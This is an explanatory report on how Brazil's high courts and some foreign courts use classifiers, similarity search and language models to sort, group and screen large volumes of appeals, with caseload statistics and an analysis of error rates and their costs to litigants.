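# AI decision support in high courts with heavy appeal caseloads

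## Why some high courts receive more appeals than judges can read

A high court sits at or near the top of a country's judicial system and hears appeals from the courts below. Its judges usually accept the facts as the lower courts found them and decide whether those courts applied the law correctly. Their rulings guide other courts. In some countries, more appeals arrive than the judges can read, so the courts have turned to decision support, which is software that sorts, finds, summarises or drafts material for a judge, who still makes the decision.

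Brazil is an extreme and well-documented example. Its Superior Court of Justice (STJ), with 33 judges, has the last word on non-constitutional federal law. Constitutional questions go to the Supreme Federal Court (STF), which has 11 judges. In 2025 the STJ received 508,666 cases and issued 781,783 decisions, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), the closing report of the court's president, Antonio Herman Benjamin.

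### Admissibility, merits and two ways to cut repetition

A judge first decides whether an appeal is admissible, meaning that it meets the conditions for being heard, such as being filed on time or raising a point of law rather than disputing the evidence. If it is, the judge then considers the merits, meaning whether the appellant is right. A judge who refuses an appeal as inadmissible leaves the lower court's ruling in place without saying whether it was correct.

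Most appeals to the STJ fail at admission, before the judges consider the merits. The STJ's *Composição* (2026), its statistical bulletin for June, covers 225,311 decisions from the first half of 2026 on special appeals (appeals to the STJ on a point of federal law) and on related challenges to refusals by lower courts. The judges declined to admit the filing in 65% of these decisions, rejected it on the merits in 20% and granted it in 9%. The rest had other outcomes. The defects that block admission recur in much the same form from file to file, which makes them an obvious first target for software.

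Brazilian law has two procedures that spare the top courts from answering the same question thousands of times. The first, general repercussion, applies at the STF. A party who appeals to the STF on a constitutional point, known as an extraordinary appeal, must show that the issue matters beyond the parties. If the STF agrees, the issue becomes a numbered theme, and lower courts hold similar cases until the STF rules, then apply its ruling. Otherwise, the appeal ends.

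The STJ uses a procedure for repetitive appeals. When many appeals turn on one legal question, the court picks a few lead cases, fixes the wording of the question and suspends the other appeals, usually in the courts they came from. It then decides the lead cases and states a rule, which the lower courts apply to the appeals they had on hold. Between August 2024 and July 2026, the STJ opened 191 of these questions, known as themes, and decided 139.

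General repercussion filters out appeals whose issues have no wider importance. The repetitive procedure only groups appeals already filed, and for most of its history the STJ had no comparable filter (a 2026 law on "relevance" now provides one). Both devices also require someone to notice that a new appeal raises the same question as an existing numbered theme, which is a large job in a court with half a million new cases a year.

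### The path of one special appeal

If a bank customer in São Paulo loses a loan dispute in the state's appeal court and thinks the judges misread federal consumer law, her lawyer can file a special appeal with that same court. The court's president or vice-president first checks whether the appeal is admissible and, if it is, sends the file to the STJ in Brasília. If it isn't, she can file an *agravo*, an appeal against the refusal, which also sends the file to the STJ.

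Far more cases take the second route. The law firm BMA, citing the court's statistics for 2025, counted 316,153 of these agravos, more than 60% of all new cases, and 53,751 special appeals. The local check does help predict which appeals will succeed, though. STJ judges granted 29% of special appeals and 4% of agravos in the first half of 2026, according to the court's figures.

At the STJ, the registry receives and records the electronic file. Registry staff and an admissibility unit under the court's presidency then carry out triage, the first sorting of appeals, to decide which may proceed, where they go and in what order. If the unit finds a plain defect, the appeal stays with the presidency, staff prepare a refusal and the president signs it. By late September 2025, triage had sent 41% of that year's cases to the presidency, according to the STJ's *Relatório de Desempenho Institucional*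 (2025).

Benjamin's report credits the unit with stopping more than 250,000 cases in two years, and adds that the panels upheld 98.47% of its refusals up to March 2026. That percentage measures agreement inside one court, where the panels work under the same pressure as the unit and rarely reverse anyone's decisions. The report also describes challenges to these refusals as very rare, which is hard to reconcile with the STJ's own bulletin. Parties filed 35,587 internal appeals against the presidency's decisions in the first half of 2026, about 32 for every 100 final decisions it signed. The presidency also signs other kinds of decisions, so the comparison is rough, but the court-wide rate was almost the same, at 33.9%.

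If the customer's appeal passes triage, an electronic draw assigns it to a judge, unless one has already handled a related case, in which case that judge gets it. The assigned judge becomes the rapporteur, who studies the case and reports on it to the other judges. Each judge heads an office, called a chambers, that now has 38 staff. The staff read the file, look up earlier rulings and write a draft, which the judge approves, corrects or sends back.

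The rapporteur may then sign the decision alone or take the case to a panel. The court has six panels of five judges, two each for public, private and criminal law. Single judges make most of the decisions. BMA gives 560,938 single-judge decisions for 2025, against 221,223 by panels. Panels seldom need to meet in person, since most cases can now go through virtual sessions, in which the judges enter their votes in an electronic system.

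If the rapporteur, ruling alone, decides against the customer, the customer can file an internal appeal to the panel. Only 3.8% of the internal appeals of this type that the STJ decided in the first half of 2026 succeeded. If the appeal fails, the file returns to São Paulo or, if the customer still has a constitutional argument, her lawyer can try an extraordinary appeal to the STF.

### How many minutes a decision gets

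The 781,783 decisions of 2025 average roughly 23,700 for each of the 33 judges, or about 108 a day over 220 working days. If a judge spent an entire eight-hour day on them, with no sessions, meetings or lawyers to receive, each decision would get just under four and a half minutes.

The calculation is rough, and the result depends on which decisions are counted. The total includes rulings on internal appeals, so one dispute can be counted two or three times. The president signs a large share of the decisions, which leaves fewer for the other judges. The table recalculates the figure from the STJ's bulletin. The bulletin lists 557,863 decisions in main cases for 2025 and a total of 424,079 final decisions for January to June 2026, of which the presidency signed 112,009. The table counts half a year as 110 working days.

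| Basis of the count | Decisions per judge per working day | Time for each in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions of 2025, 33 judges | 108 | 4 min 27 s |
| Main cases only, 2025, 33 judges | 77 | 6 min 15 s |
| The 30 panel seats, first half of 2026, leaving out the president and vice-president | 93 | 5 min 11 s |
| The presidency alone, first half of 2026 | 1,018 | 28 s |

An ordinary judge has about five or six minutes per appeal, whichever way the time is counted. The 28 seconds in the last row is too little time to read an appeal. Whoever signs refusals at that pace can only certify the work of the unit that prepared them, perhaps after checking a sample of files more closely.

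Panel decisions, however, lower the average time available per reading. Five judges take part in an ordinary panel ruling, and if each of them read every file that came before the panel, the 2025 total would leave about two minutes per reading. Judges' totals also vary widely, from 6,153 to 15,215 final decisions among those who held panel seats throughout the first half of 2026. Most importantly, some decisions take far more work than others. A refusal for a missed deadline may require only checking a date and writing a few lines, while the ruling in a repetitive appeal can settle thousands of cases and take months.

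Judging by the average, the judges cannot be reading most files in full, and other people read them instead. Spread over 38 staff, 23,700 decisions come to about 620 a person each year, or just under three per working day. That is a heavy workload but a possible one, even allowing for staff who do not draft, and since late 2024 temporary judges working remotely have done some of the drafting. The judges were therefore already delegating much of this work before the court began using software.

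### Other high courts

The STF's load is lighter, but still far more than its judges can read closely. It issued about 60,000 decisions in the first half of 2026, over 11,000 of them by panels or the full court, according to BMA. For each of the 11 judges, that averages about 50 decisions per working day, or a little under ten minutes per decision. This average has the same caveats as the STJ's.

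In France, two courts, the Court of Cassation and the Council of State, together handle the kinds of cases that go to the STJ. According to Benjamin's report, each has around 200 judges and issues 10,000 to 20,000 decisions a year. These are round numbers from a Brazilian author with a case to make, but even the higher figure works out to about 100 decisions per judge per year, fewer than an STJ judge averages in a single day.

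The same report makes a misleading comparison between the STJ and the Supreme Court of India, which it lists as having 34 judges and making about 1,000 decisions a year for a population of 1.4 billion. India's Supreme Court disposes of tens of thousands of matters a year, many of them through short orders refusing permission to appeal. The figure of 1,000 appears to count only full, reasoned judgments, whereas the Brazilian total includes every brief refusal. If both courts' decisions were counted the same way, the STJ's total would be perhaps ten or twenty times India's, not several hundred times. Like the STJ, India's Supreme Court must sort through a great many petitions to find the few that deserve a full hearing.

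### Why the volume keeps growing

The STJ assigned 14,087 cases in 1990, its first full year, and 534,341 in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of appeals it received rose from 280,358 to 393,923, and cases that start in the STJ itself, mainly petitions for habeas corpus against unlawful detention, doubled from 55,493 to 114,608, according to the STJ's *Relatório de Gestão do exercício de 2025* (2026).

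Benjamin mainly blames the rules of access. He says the STJ has become a "universal third instance" that can review any decision by Brazil's 27 state appeal courts and six federal regional courts. The bank customer's route supports his view. The local court's refusal should end weak appeals, but it leads to a new case in Brasília, and a refusal by a single STJ judge can lead to another round before a panel. It can be rational for a losing party to persist, because about one in eleven special appeals and agravos succeeds, and a party that owes money may gain from the delay even when it loses.

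A second cause is mass litigation. When a bank uses one contract with millions of customers, or a health insurer applies one exclusion to all its policyholders, a single disputed clause can lead to thousands of nearly identical lawsuits. Banking contracts, the sale of goods and property, and the provision of services are among the STJ's ten most common subjects. Banco do Brasil was a party in 6,786 of the cases that reached the court in the first half of 2026.

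The state is also a frequent party, in several roles. São Paulo's public prosecutors lead the STJ's list of frequent parties for those six months, with 27,134 cases, but in criminal cases it is often the defendant who goes to the STJ, so the prosecutors are not necessarily the main source of appeals. Among those who bring cases, São Paulo's public defenders, who represent people unable to pay a lawyer, come first with 2,956, followed by the federal government with 2,676 and the national social security institute (INSS) with 2,450. Over the past five years the INSS comes first, with 47,222. A government body that applies one rule to millions of pensions or tax bills has a strong reason to defend its reading of that rule all the way to the last court.

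Criminal cases have had the fastest sustained growth, averaging almost 10% a year since 2020. They include many of the habeas corpus petitions, and drug trafficking alone accounted for 23,464 new cases in the first half of 2026. Repetitive appeals help less with criminal cases than with bank contracts, because the outcome often depends on the circumstances of a particular arrest or sentence.

The STJ's intake has risen while the backlog across Brazil's courts has fallen, which suggests that the country's heavy litigation does not fully explain the court's caseload. Brazilian courts received about 39 million new cases in 2024, according to Barroso and Mello's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2025). They began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, down from 84,374,909 in 2023. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports these backlog figures from the National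 Council of Justice (CNJ), the body that makes administrative rules for courts and can discipline judges. The STJ receives only about one case for every 80 that Brazilians file, so a small increase in how often losing parties appeal to it can overwhelm it even while the lower courts reduce their backlog.

### Three kinds of tool

Courts with this problem use three main kinds of software, often in combination.

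A classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed set of labels. Its developers train it on past appeals that people have labelled, for example with the reason for refusal or a theme number, and it learns which features of a text tend to go with each label. It then gives a new appeal a score for every label, such as 0.92 for one theme and 0.03 for another. The court acts on suggestions that score above a threshold it sets, and staff review the rest. A higher threshold lets fewer mistakes through but leaves staff more appeals to review. The classifier can assign only the labels it was trained on, so an appeal that raises a new question will either score low on every label or be given the wrong one.

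Embedding search needs no such list. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place similar texts close together. To compare two appeals, the software usually measures the angle between their embeddings. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the geometric length of each list. A result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means that the texts have little in common. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so they score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. A clerk can take one appeal and retrieve the most similar ones among hundreds of thousands, even where the lawyers chose different words. But the search compares only the texts, so it may match two appeals that tell nearly the same story but depend on different points of law.

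A large language model can summarise, answer questions and write. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it produces whole paragraphs by repeating that prediction, a fragment of a word at a time. Given an appeal and an instruction, it can return a summary of the arguments or a draft ruling. According to Barroso and Mello, generative systems create new content, whereas earlier systems only analysed or sorted existing content, and courts use generative systems for case reports and suggested decisions. Errors in free text are harder to catch than a wrong label. A draft can seem competent even if it cites a precedent that does not exist or leaves out the one argument that should have won.

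## Sorting appeals by admissibility and legal issue

Brazil's top courts started with classifiers, years before they had language models. The STF and the University of Brasília created the VICTOR project at the end of 2017 and began work on it in 2018 (Coelho, 2025, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*). VICTOR reads an extraordinary appeal and suggests which general repercussion theme it raises, a job that staff used to do entirely by hand. The court can then apply any ruling it has already made on that theme, so a wrong match can lead it to decide the appeal under a ruling on a different legal question.

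### From scanned page to suggested theme

The university team published its data, so outsiders can follow the sorting step by step. *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) describes 45,532 extraordinary appeals containing 692,966 documents and 4.6 million pages, or about 100 pages per appeal. Most cases reached the STF as PDF scans of paper, with stamps, stains and handwriting. In roughly one in ten files, petitions, orders and rulings ran together with no index.

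If a file contains only images, the software first uses optical character recognition to convert them into text. If the file already contains text, the software checks its quality and runs recognition again where the text is garbled. It then removes very common words, cuts the rest to their stems and joins each statute reference into one unit, so that "Lei 11.419" becomes LEI_11419. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. For example, if a stamp hides a statute number, the classifier cannot use that number to sort the appeal.

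The software next assigns each page one of six labels: the extraordinary appeal itself, the agravo against a refusal, the trial court's judgment, the appeal court's ruling, a court order, or "other", for certificates and the remaining paperwork. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, da Silva and colleagues, 2018) began with 6,814 training documents that four specialist lawyers had sorted. By 2020 the labelled collection had grown to 628,820. In the 2020 version, a neural network takes roughly the first 500 words of each page and predicts its type. A second model then uses the sequence of pages to correct labels that do not fit, because a page from the middle of a judgment usually sits next to other pages of the same judgment.

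To match an appeal to a theme, the software converts its words into numbers, known as features. The researchers used a weighting called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, a word's weight is n × log(N/d), where n is the number of times the word appears in the appeal, N is the number of appeals in the collection and d is the number of appeals that contain the word. A word found in every appeal gets a weight of zero, however often it appears, because log 1 is 0. A word that appears 20 times in one appeal and is found in a tenth of the collection gets 20 × log 10, which is 20 in base-10 logarithms. The software represents the appeal as a long list of these weights, which doesn't record the order of the words.

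A classifier then scores the list. The method that worked best, XGBoost, builds 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the word weights, such as whether the weight of "pension" is above a certain value, and each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees produce a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one classifier for each of the 28 most frequent themes and one for a catch-all label covering the rest. An appeal receives every label for which it scores at least 0.5.

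In the last step, an analyst compares the suggested theme with the appeal and decides whether it fits. The STF told Coelho that VICTOR is not allowed to assign a theme without this supervision, and that the same rule applies to every AI tool in the court.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean little

Suppose a court receives 100,000 appeals, of which 5,000 are admissible, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time on each group.

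| | Classifier passes | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible appeals | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Inadmissible appeals | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |

The classifier rejects 250 good appeals and passes 4,750 bad ones. Its accuracy, the share of all appeals it gets right, is 95%, the same as that of a rule that rejects every appeal.

Precision and recall distinguish this classifier from the rule that rejects every appeal. Precision is the share of passed appeals that are admissible, here 4,750 out of 9,500, or 50%. Recall is the share of admissible appeals that the classifier passes, here 4,750 out of 5,000, or 95%. The rule that rejects everything has a recall of zero. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This classifier's F1 score is 0.66, and the score falls towards zero when either measure does.

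A lower threshold for passing would save some of those 250 good appeals, but staff would have more than 4,750 bad ones to read.

The underlying difficulty is class imbalance, where some labels are far more common than others. When there are several labels, researchers calculate F1 for each and average the scores. A weighted average gives common labels more influence, while a macro average counts every label equally, so failure on a rare label lowers the average noticeably.

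A test set dominated by one type of case can also inflate a real system's score. *LegalBench-BR* (de Carvalho Neto, 2026) tested how well the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sorted appeals from the state court of Santa Catarina by area of law. The model scored 94.5% on a set in which 78% of the cases were civil, but 65.7% on 105 cases drawn equally from five areas. Its F1 on administrative law was 0.08, because it tended to label doubtful cases as civil. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. It had also helped to write the labels, which probably raised the first score, so rebalancing does not account for all of the 29-point drop.

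### How well VICTOR did, and whether the STF still uses it

The 2020 version of VICTOR was good at matching appeals to themes, as measured by F1 score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that the best classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.90 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.88. Giving every appeal the most common label would have scored 0.37 and 0.02 on the same measures.

Scores varied considerably between themes. Theme 951 scored above 0.99, but theme 232 scored only 0.69. Theme 6, on whether the state must pay for high-cost medicines, scored 0.78. Theme 339, on the duty of judges to give reasons, scored 0.74, perhaps because lawyers can add a complaint about missing reasons to an appeal on any subject, so the surrounding vocabulary varies.

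Sorting pages into document types went less well. The neural network had a macro F1 of 0.71, which rose to 0.75 when the second model took neighbouring pages into account. The weighted score was 0.95, but labelling every page "other" would have scored 0.87. About a third of the appeal petition pages were mislabelled "other".

The court's legal experts believed that the pages labelled "other" contained little information about an appeal's theme, so the researchers trained one classifier without those pages and another with them. Contrary to the experts' expectations, including the pages raised the weighted F1 from 0.85 to 0.90. However, the classifier may have relied on information that isn't legally relevant. For example, a certificate or covering letter may reveal which agency or court a case came from, which can help predict the theme without being a legal reason for it.

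VICTOR was still in use in June 2025, when the STF's technology department answered Coelho's questions. The department said that the system was fully deployed, that the University of Brasília no longer worked on it, and that VICTOR's success rate was about 90% for the most common themes. Legal specialists on the staff check the results. The court stores VICTOR's suggestions but publishes no report on the system's performance.

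The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the court did not say whether it meant accuracy, precision or recall. If the number comes from analysts confirming or correcting suggestions, it is closest to precision and would not account for appeals where VICTOR should have suggested a theme but did not. It also covers only frequent themes, because VICTOR automatically switches off themes that rarely come up. The 2020 study covered 28 themes, when theme numbering had already reached 975.

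Coelho worries that people cannot find out whether VICTOR has stopped recognising the theme of their case, and that the court might then treat two appeals on the same question differently. The risk is probably small, because themes that VICTOR no longer recognises go back to the analysts, who sorted all themes before 2018. The court could largely answer the objection by publishing a list of the switched-off themes, which would take little effort.

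### Forty minutes to five seconds

The best-known claim about VICTOR is that it does in a few seconds what took a member of staff about 40 minutes. The claim appears to come from statements the court and its university partners made around the launch rather than from a timed trial, and others have since repeated it. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under the auspices of UNESCO, puts the analysis at about five seconds.

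The comparison's figure of 40 minutes for a person to sort a case is somewhat high but roughly plausible. Luz de Araujo and colleagues state that the STF received about 42,000 cases every six months and that people spent 22,000 hours sorting them, which is about 31 minutes per case. At eight hours a day, 22,000 hours is the work of about 25 people for half a year.

The five-second figure is less informative because it covers only the time VICTOR needs to make a suggestion. An analyst still has to open the appeal and check the suggestion. The time saved is 31 minutes minus the time spent checking, and neither the court nor the university has given a figure for the checking. When Coelho asked how long VICTOR takes, the STF gave no figure in seconds and replied that the suggestion appears as soon as the appeal enters its electronic system.

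### Newer models on the same files

Researchers have continued to use the VICTOR data. The dataset's page, *Victor*, lists a 2022 follow-up by the same group that combines multiple kinds of information about each page with the order of the pages. In *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs*, Bertho (2025) tested whether language models recognise document types better than older classifiers.

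Both older methods used TF-IDF. Naive Bayes estimates how typical each word is of each label. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates one label from the others, and Bertho set it to penalise errors on rare labels more heavily. Bertho compared these methods with two versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of small open models, with 270 million and 4 billion parameters. Bertho fine-tuned (further trained) both on the labelled documents. The table gives F1 for each type on 25,303 test documents.

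| Document type | Test documents | Naive Bayes | SVM | Gemma 3, 270M | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal court ruling | 197 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Agravo | 203 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Admissibility order | 146 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Extraordinary appeal | 301 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Trial judgment | 262 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Other | 24,194 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
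| Macro average | | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | | 96.14% | 98.02% | 98.25% | 98.35% |

Naive Bayes behaves almost exactly like a rule that labels every document "other". Nearly 96% of the documents are "other", so the model classifies 96% correctly even though it recognises little else and misses every agravo.

The SVM and the two Gemma models perform almost equally well. According to Bertho, this is because document types depend on stock phrases, which simple word counts pick up well. The language models may also have been held back because they read only the opening of each document, up to 768 or 1,024 word fragments, while the SVM had the full text. The result applies only to document types. Deciding which constitutional question an appeal raises takes more understanding, and a larger model might do better at that. For page sorting, though, a court could save money by using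 the SVM.

Bertho also asked a chat version of Gemma 3 to explain each decision in legal Portuguese. The prompt included the ten words or phrases that most influenced the SVM's choice, and on 30 documents the explanations repeated 79% of them. This score measures how much the chat model copied from the prompt more than whether its explanation reflects the actual basis for the decision. In a second experiment, the smaller Gemma model chose the label and the chat model still received the SVM's word list. The explanations scored about the same, 0.76 to 0.77 in both versions, although in one of them the listed words came from a model that had not made the decision, which a clerk could not tell from reading the explanation.

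*LegalAnalytics* describes a system that matches extraordinary appeals to themes, which was VICTOR's original task. It adds LIME, a method that repeatedly removes words from the text and records how the score changes. The system highlights the words whose removal changes the score most and shows them next to comparable precedents. This ties the explanation to the model that chose the theme, which is an improvement on asking a second model for a plausible account. Dozens of legal experts tried the system and liked it, which is good evidence that the display is helpful, but experts can also like a tool that highlights convincing passages in support of the wrong theme.

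### The STJ's admissibility unit

The STJ's admissibility unit, formally the Office for Admissibility, Repetitive Appeals and Relevance, has a harsher purpose than VICTOR because it stops cases. The unit existed before the current wave of AI. By the STJ's count, it stopped more than 250,000 cases between August 2024 and July 2026, or 8,333 for each chambers.

The court reports that panels upheld 98.47% of the unit's refusals up to March 2026, but it does not say whether this is a share of all refusals or only of those that parties challenged. If it counted only challenged refusals, panels reversed about 1.5% of them, which is below the court-wide success rate of 3.8% for such internal appeals. If it counted all refusals, the result is close to what the court's usual rates would produce. With about 32 challenges for every 100 decisions and a 3.8% success rate, panels would reverse roughly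 one decision in 100.

An upheld rate does not measure how accurately a court sorts appeals. In the example of 100,000 appeals, the classifier rejected 90,500, including 250 that were admissible. Even if all 250 appellants had challenged the refusal and won, 99.7% of the court's refusals would have stood, although it had turned away one admissible appeal in 20. The rate depends mostly on how many inadmissible appeals arrive. In a court where 1.53% of appeals were admissible, rejecting everything would produce an upheld rate of exactly 98.47%. The rate also leaves out the inadmissible appeals that the unit let through, which are the errors the chambers would notice first.

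The STJ has also been building an AI tool for this work called *Admissibilidade Cotejada*. *Cotejar* means to compare texts side by side. Judging only by its name, the tool might compare the local court's reasons for refusing an appeal with the arguments in the agravo, because an agravo that fails to answer those reasons is itself inadmissible. Benjamin's report for the STJ says the tool offers new resources to improve the flow of cases, but does not explain how it works or how often it is right.

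Neither the 98.47% rate nor the count of 250,000 cases can serve as a test of the AI, because both mostly reflect work done without the finished tool. The court delivered the tool's last functions in June 2026, three months after the period covered by the 98.47% ended, though staff may have used some of the earlier functions before then. Only the last few weeks of the 250,000-case count came after June.

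Later figures may be even harder to interpret. In 2026 the STJ amended its internal rules to let the presidency decide, within the court's three specialised sections, internal appeals against refusals that the unit prepared. A further regulation has yet to set out the details. The change is meant to avoid distributing these appeals to the chambers, which makes sense as a way to save time. But the panels have been the main outside check on the unit, and an upheld rate will mean less if the same office issues the refusals and handles the appeals against them. The amendment also lets lawyers attach a structured summary to their filings. Software could read such a summary without most of the text recognition and page-sorting that VICTOR needed.

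### Routing in France, flagging in Colombia

Courts can sort appeals to route them as well as to refuse them. France's Court of Cassation uses a classifier to help decide which of its chambers should take a civil appeal. Each chamber is a division of the court that specialises in an area of law, such as employment or commerce. The software reads the appellant's main brief and suggests a chamber based on how the court routed earlier cases. A mistake causes some delay, because the wrong chamber has to pass the file on, but the appeal survives and the people who receive it have good reason to report the error. The court therefore learns of the classifier's mistakes in the normal course of work.

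Colombia's Constitutional Court has a caseload closer to Brazil's. Lower courts send it every judgment in a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. It receives hundreds of thousands of these judgments a year and must choose very few for review. PretorIA, the tool it presented in 2020, tags the judgments by preset criteria, lets staff search them and produces statistics about them, but does not choose the cases. Its designers used a method that models topics by their vocabulary, instead of a neural network, so that staff could trace a tag back to the words behind it.

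PretorIA's errors are harder to notice than those of the French system. If it fails to tag a judgment about a patient denied treatment, for example, no one rejects the case, but staff who search by tag will not find it, and the claimant never learns of the error. Because the court can review so few cases, failing to flag one has nearly the same effect as rejecting it.

### Who pays for a wrong rejection

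Screening errors affect the court and litigants differently. When the STJ's unit passes an inadmissible appeal, a judge's chambers spends a few minutes on it. When the unit rejects an admissible one, the appellant has to notice the mistake, pay a lawyer to file an internal appeal and wait. In civil cases, the appellant also risks a fine of 1% to 5% of the value of the case if a panel unanimously finds the internal appeal plainly inadmissible or unfounded. A bank can absorb that risk, but its customer may give up, and the mistaken rejection will then appear in the unit's record as a decision that stood.

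The court also chooses the threshold, and receiving half a million cases a year gives it a reason to choose a strict one. Nothing suggests that the STJ has done so in bad faith, but an institution that mainly experiences one kind of error will tend to correct for it.

Wrong rejections can also lead to more wrong rejections. A classifier learns from past decisions, and if nobody challenged a mistaken rejection, it enters the training data as a correct one. The next version then learns to repeat the mistake.

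Some litigants are more exposed to classification errors than others. Text recognition works worst on poor scans and handwriting, so an appeal from a badly equipped court or a prisoner's handwritten petition gives the classifier less usable text. Unusual cases are also at risk because the model has seen few examples of them, as the low scores for rare labels show. Luz de Araujo and colleagues break their results down by theme and document type, but not by court of origin, type of party or scan quality, so their results can't show whether VICTOR serves some groups worse than others. A court that already holds this information for every case could produce such a breakdown fairly easily.

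It is also unknown whether people sort more consistently. The natural test would be to give the same appeals to two analysts separately and count how often they agree, but the VICTOR study instead measured how often the models matched the court's labels. A classifier with an F1 of 0.90 may be about as good as the labels allow if analysts agree on 90% of appeals, but it is much worse than the analysts if they agree on 99%. The STF told Coelho that VICTOR had brought gains in "quality and balance" to the assignment of themes, but offered no measurements.

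A classifier's advantage is that it gives the same text the same score every time, while two analysts may treat identical appeals differently. But its mistakes are just as consistent. An analyst's misreading of a rule affects only their own appeals, and a colleague may catch it, whereas a classifier repeats the error in every similar appeal in the country. If someone checks for such an error, it is easier to find and fix than scattered human ones.

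To find good appeals that were wrongly rejected, a court has to review rejected appeals, including those that nobody challenged. It could give a random sample to judges who do not know the outcome. In the example, only one rejected appeal in 362 is good, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about three, too few to estimate anything. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 28, but reading it would take 5,000 hours at half an hour per appeal. It would take less time to sample most heavily from the rejections on which the classifier was least certain, where mistakes are likely to cluster, and to take a smaller random sample from the rest in case the classifier is also wrong when it is confident.

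## Grouping similar appeals and matching them to precedent

A classifier such as VICTOR can suggest only the themes on its list, so it cannot detect that 200 new appeals all raise a question the court has never answered. Similarity search can find such a cluster by grouping appeals whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold. Staff then read some of the appeals in the group and propose lead cases. If the judges agree, the court suspends the rest.

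### How the threshold shapes a group

Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation and the patient claims compensation for distress. Staff use her appeal as the model for a group, with a simplified embedding of (3, 4). Three more appeals arrive, and the software calculates each one's cosine similarity to the model. For the flat buyer's appeal in the table, the similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) ÷ (5 × 13) = 63 ÷ 65, or about 0.97.

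| Appeal | Embedding | Similarity to the model | Same legal question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second patient, different law firm | (4, 3) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Third patient, unusually detailed petition | (12, 5) | 0.86 | Yes |
| Buyer of an unfinished flat, same law firm as the model | (5, 12) | 0.97 | No |

At a threshold of 0.85, all three appeals join the group, including the flat buyer's. At 0.90 the third patient's appeal drops out but the flat buyer's stays, and at 0.965 only the flat buyer's remains. A threshold that is too low groups different cases together, and one that is too high separates duplicates. But no threshold can correct a wrong ranking, and here the law firm's house style has made an unrelated appeal look closer than the related ones.

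Choosing a better model appeal would help more. If staff had built the group around the second patient's appeal, a threshold of 0.90 would have included all three patients' appeals and excluded the flat buyer's, which has a similarity of 0.86 to the second patient's.

The method also works on simple word counts. Toledo (2025) used cosine distance in this way to match a new petition with cases pending at the STF.

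### How STJ staff use Athos

The STJ introduced its grouping system, Athos, in 2019. According to a staff manual (STJ, 2024), one section uses it to find questions for the repetitive procedure. People do more of this work than the term "automatic grouping" suggests.

Analysts start with a legal question, which they find in case-law bulletins, legal news or files they have read. They drop it if the STJ has already made it a repetitive theme or the STF has recognised its general repercussion. They then pick several model appeals and read them to check that they raise the question. They also choose which document Athos should compare, usually the ruling under appeal or the special appeal itself. The manual recommends taking models from different courts, law firms and public defenders' offices, which reduces the effect of house style on the comparison.

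The minimum similarity starts at 90%, and analysts can raise it if too many appeals match. They can also require or exclude particular words, or add a negative model, which is an example of the kind of appeal Athos should leave out. Negative models can also exclude relevant appeals. In the example above, using the flat buyer's appeal as a negative model might exclude patients' appeals filed by the same law firm.

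Analysts also have to decide how general a question should be. The manual treats compensation for distress in a health plan dispute and in a property sale as separate questions, each needing its own group, even though both concern breach of contract.

A second system, Precedentes, automatically holds incoming appeals that match a group on a list, up to a limit that staff initially set at ten. The court does not assign an appeal to a judge while it is on the list, so staff are supposed to check the list every day. They read each appeal and the ruling it challenges, then confirm or reject the appeal as a possible lead case. Precedentes often links one appeal to several groups, and staff have to work out which, if any, it belongs to. The section normally needs two suitable appeals before it sends the group to the court's precedents unit, which argues to a committee of judges that the question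 should be taken up.

A strict threshold suits this task. Two good lead cases are enough, so missing 50 similar appeals does little harm, while 50 false matches would give staff a lot of extra reading and could delay the appeals. But the same threshold would work badly for finding every appeal that a finished ruling covers. According to BMA, Athos also does this second task, identifying cases that raise the same issue as a past or forthcoming binding ruling.

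A search in the manual returned 82 candidate questions to which the section had contributed. The method evidently finds usable questions, but the count does not measure how many it misses.

### Identical claims, different judges

Finding lead cases does not stop the electronic draw from assigning identical appeals to different judges. At the STJ, ten judges in two panels handle each area of law, so two identical consumer appeals have roughly a one in ten chance of reaching the same judge and a one in two chance of reaching the same panel. Several chambers may research the same question, and the two panels may decide it differently.

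In December 2025 the STJ's AI office described the limits of the court's existing grouping tool to the technology committee, according to *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2025). The office also presented the principles of a new model meant to sort cases more precisely and suit chambers' needs. The published minutes do not name the existing tool or list its limits, so outsiders can't tell whether the problems came from the embeddings, the thresholds or how chambers used the results.

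A month later the court was planning for a collection of about 30 million documents, according to minutes of the same title (2026). The number had grown because the AI office had begun to include single-judge decisions. This addition is sensible because single judges may handle a question without a panel once the STJ has settled it, so a search limited to panel rulings can make a common question look rare.

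A collection of this size needs a lot of computer memory. If each document had one embedding of 1,000 four-byte numbers, the embeddings alone would take up about 120 gigabytes, and long documents often need several embeddings. A worldwide shortage of memory and storage had delayed the court's new AI machines, which the court expected by June.

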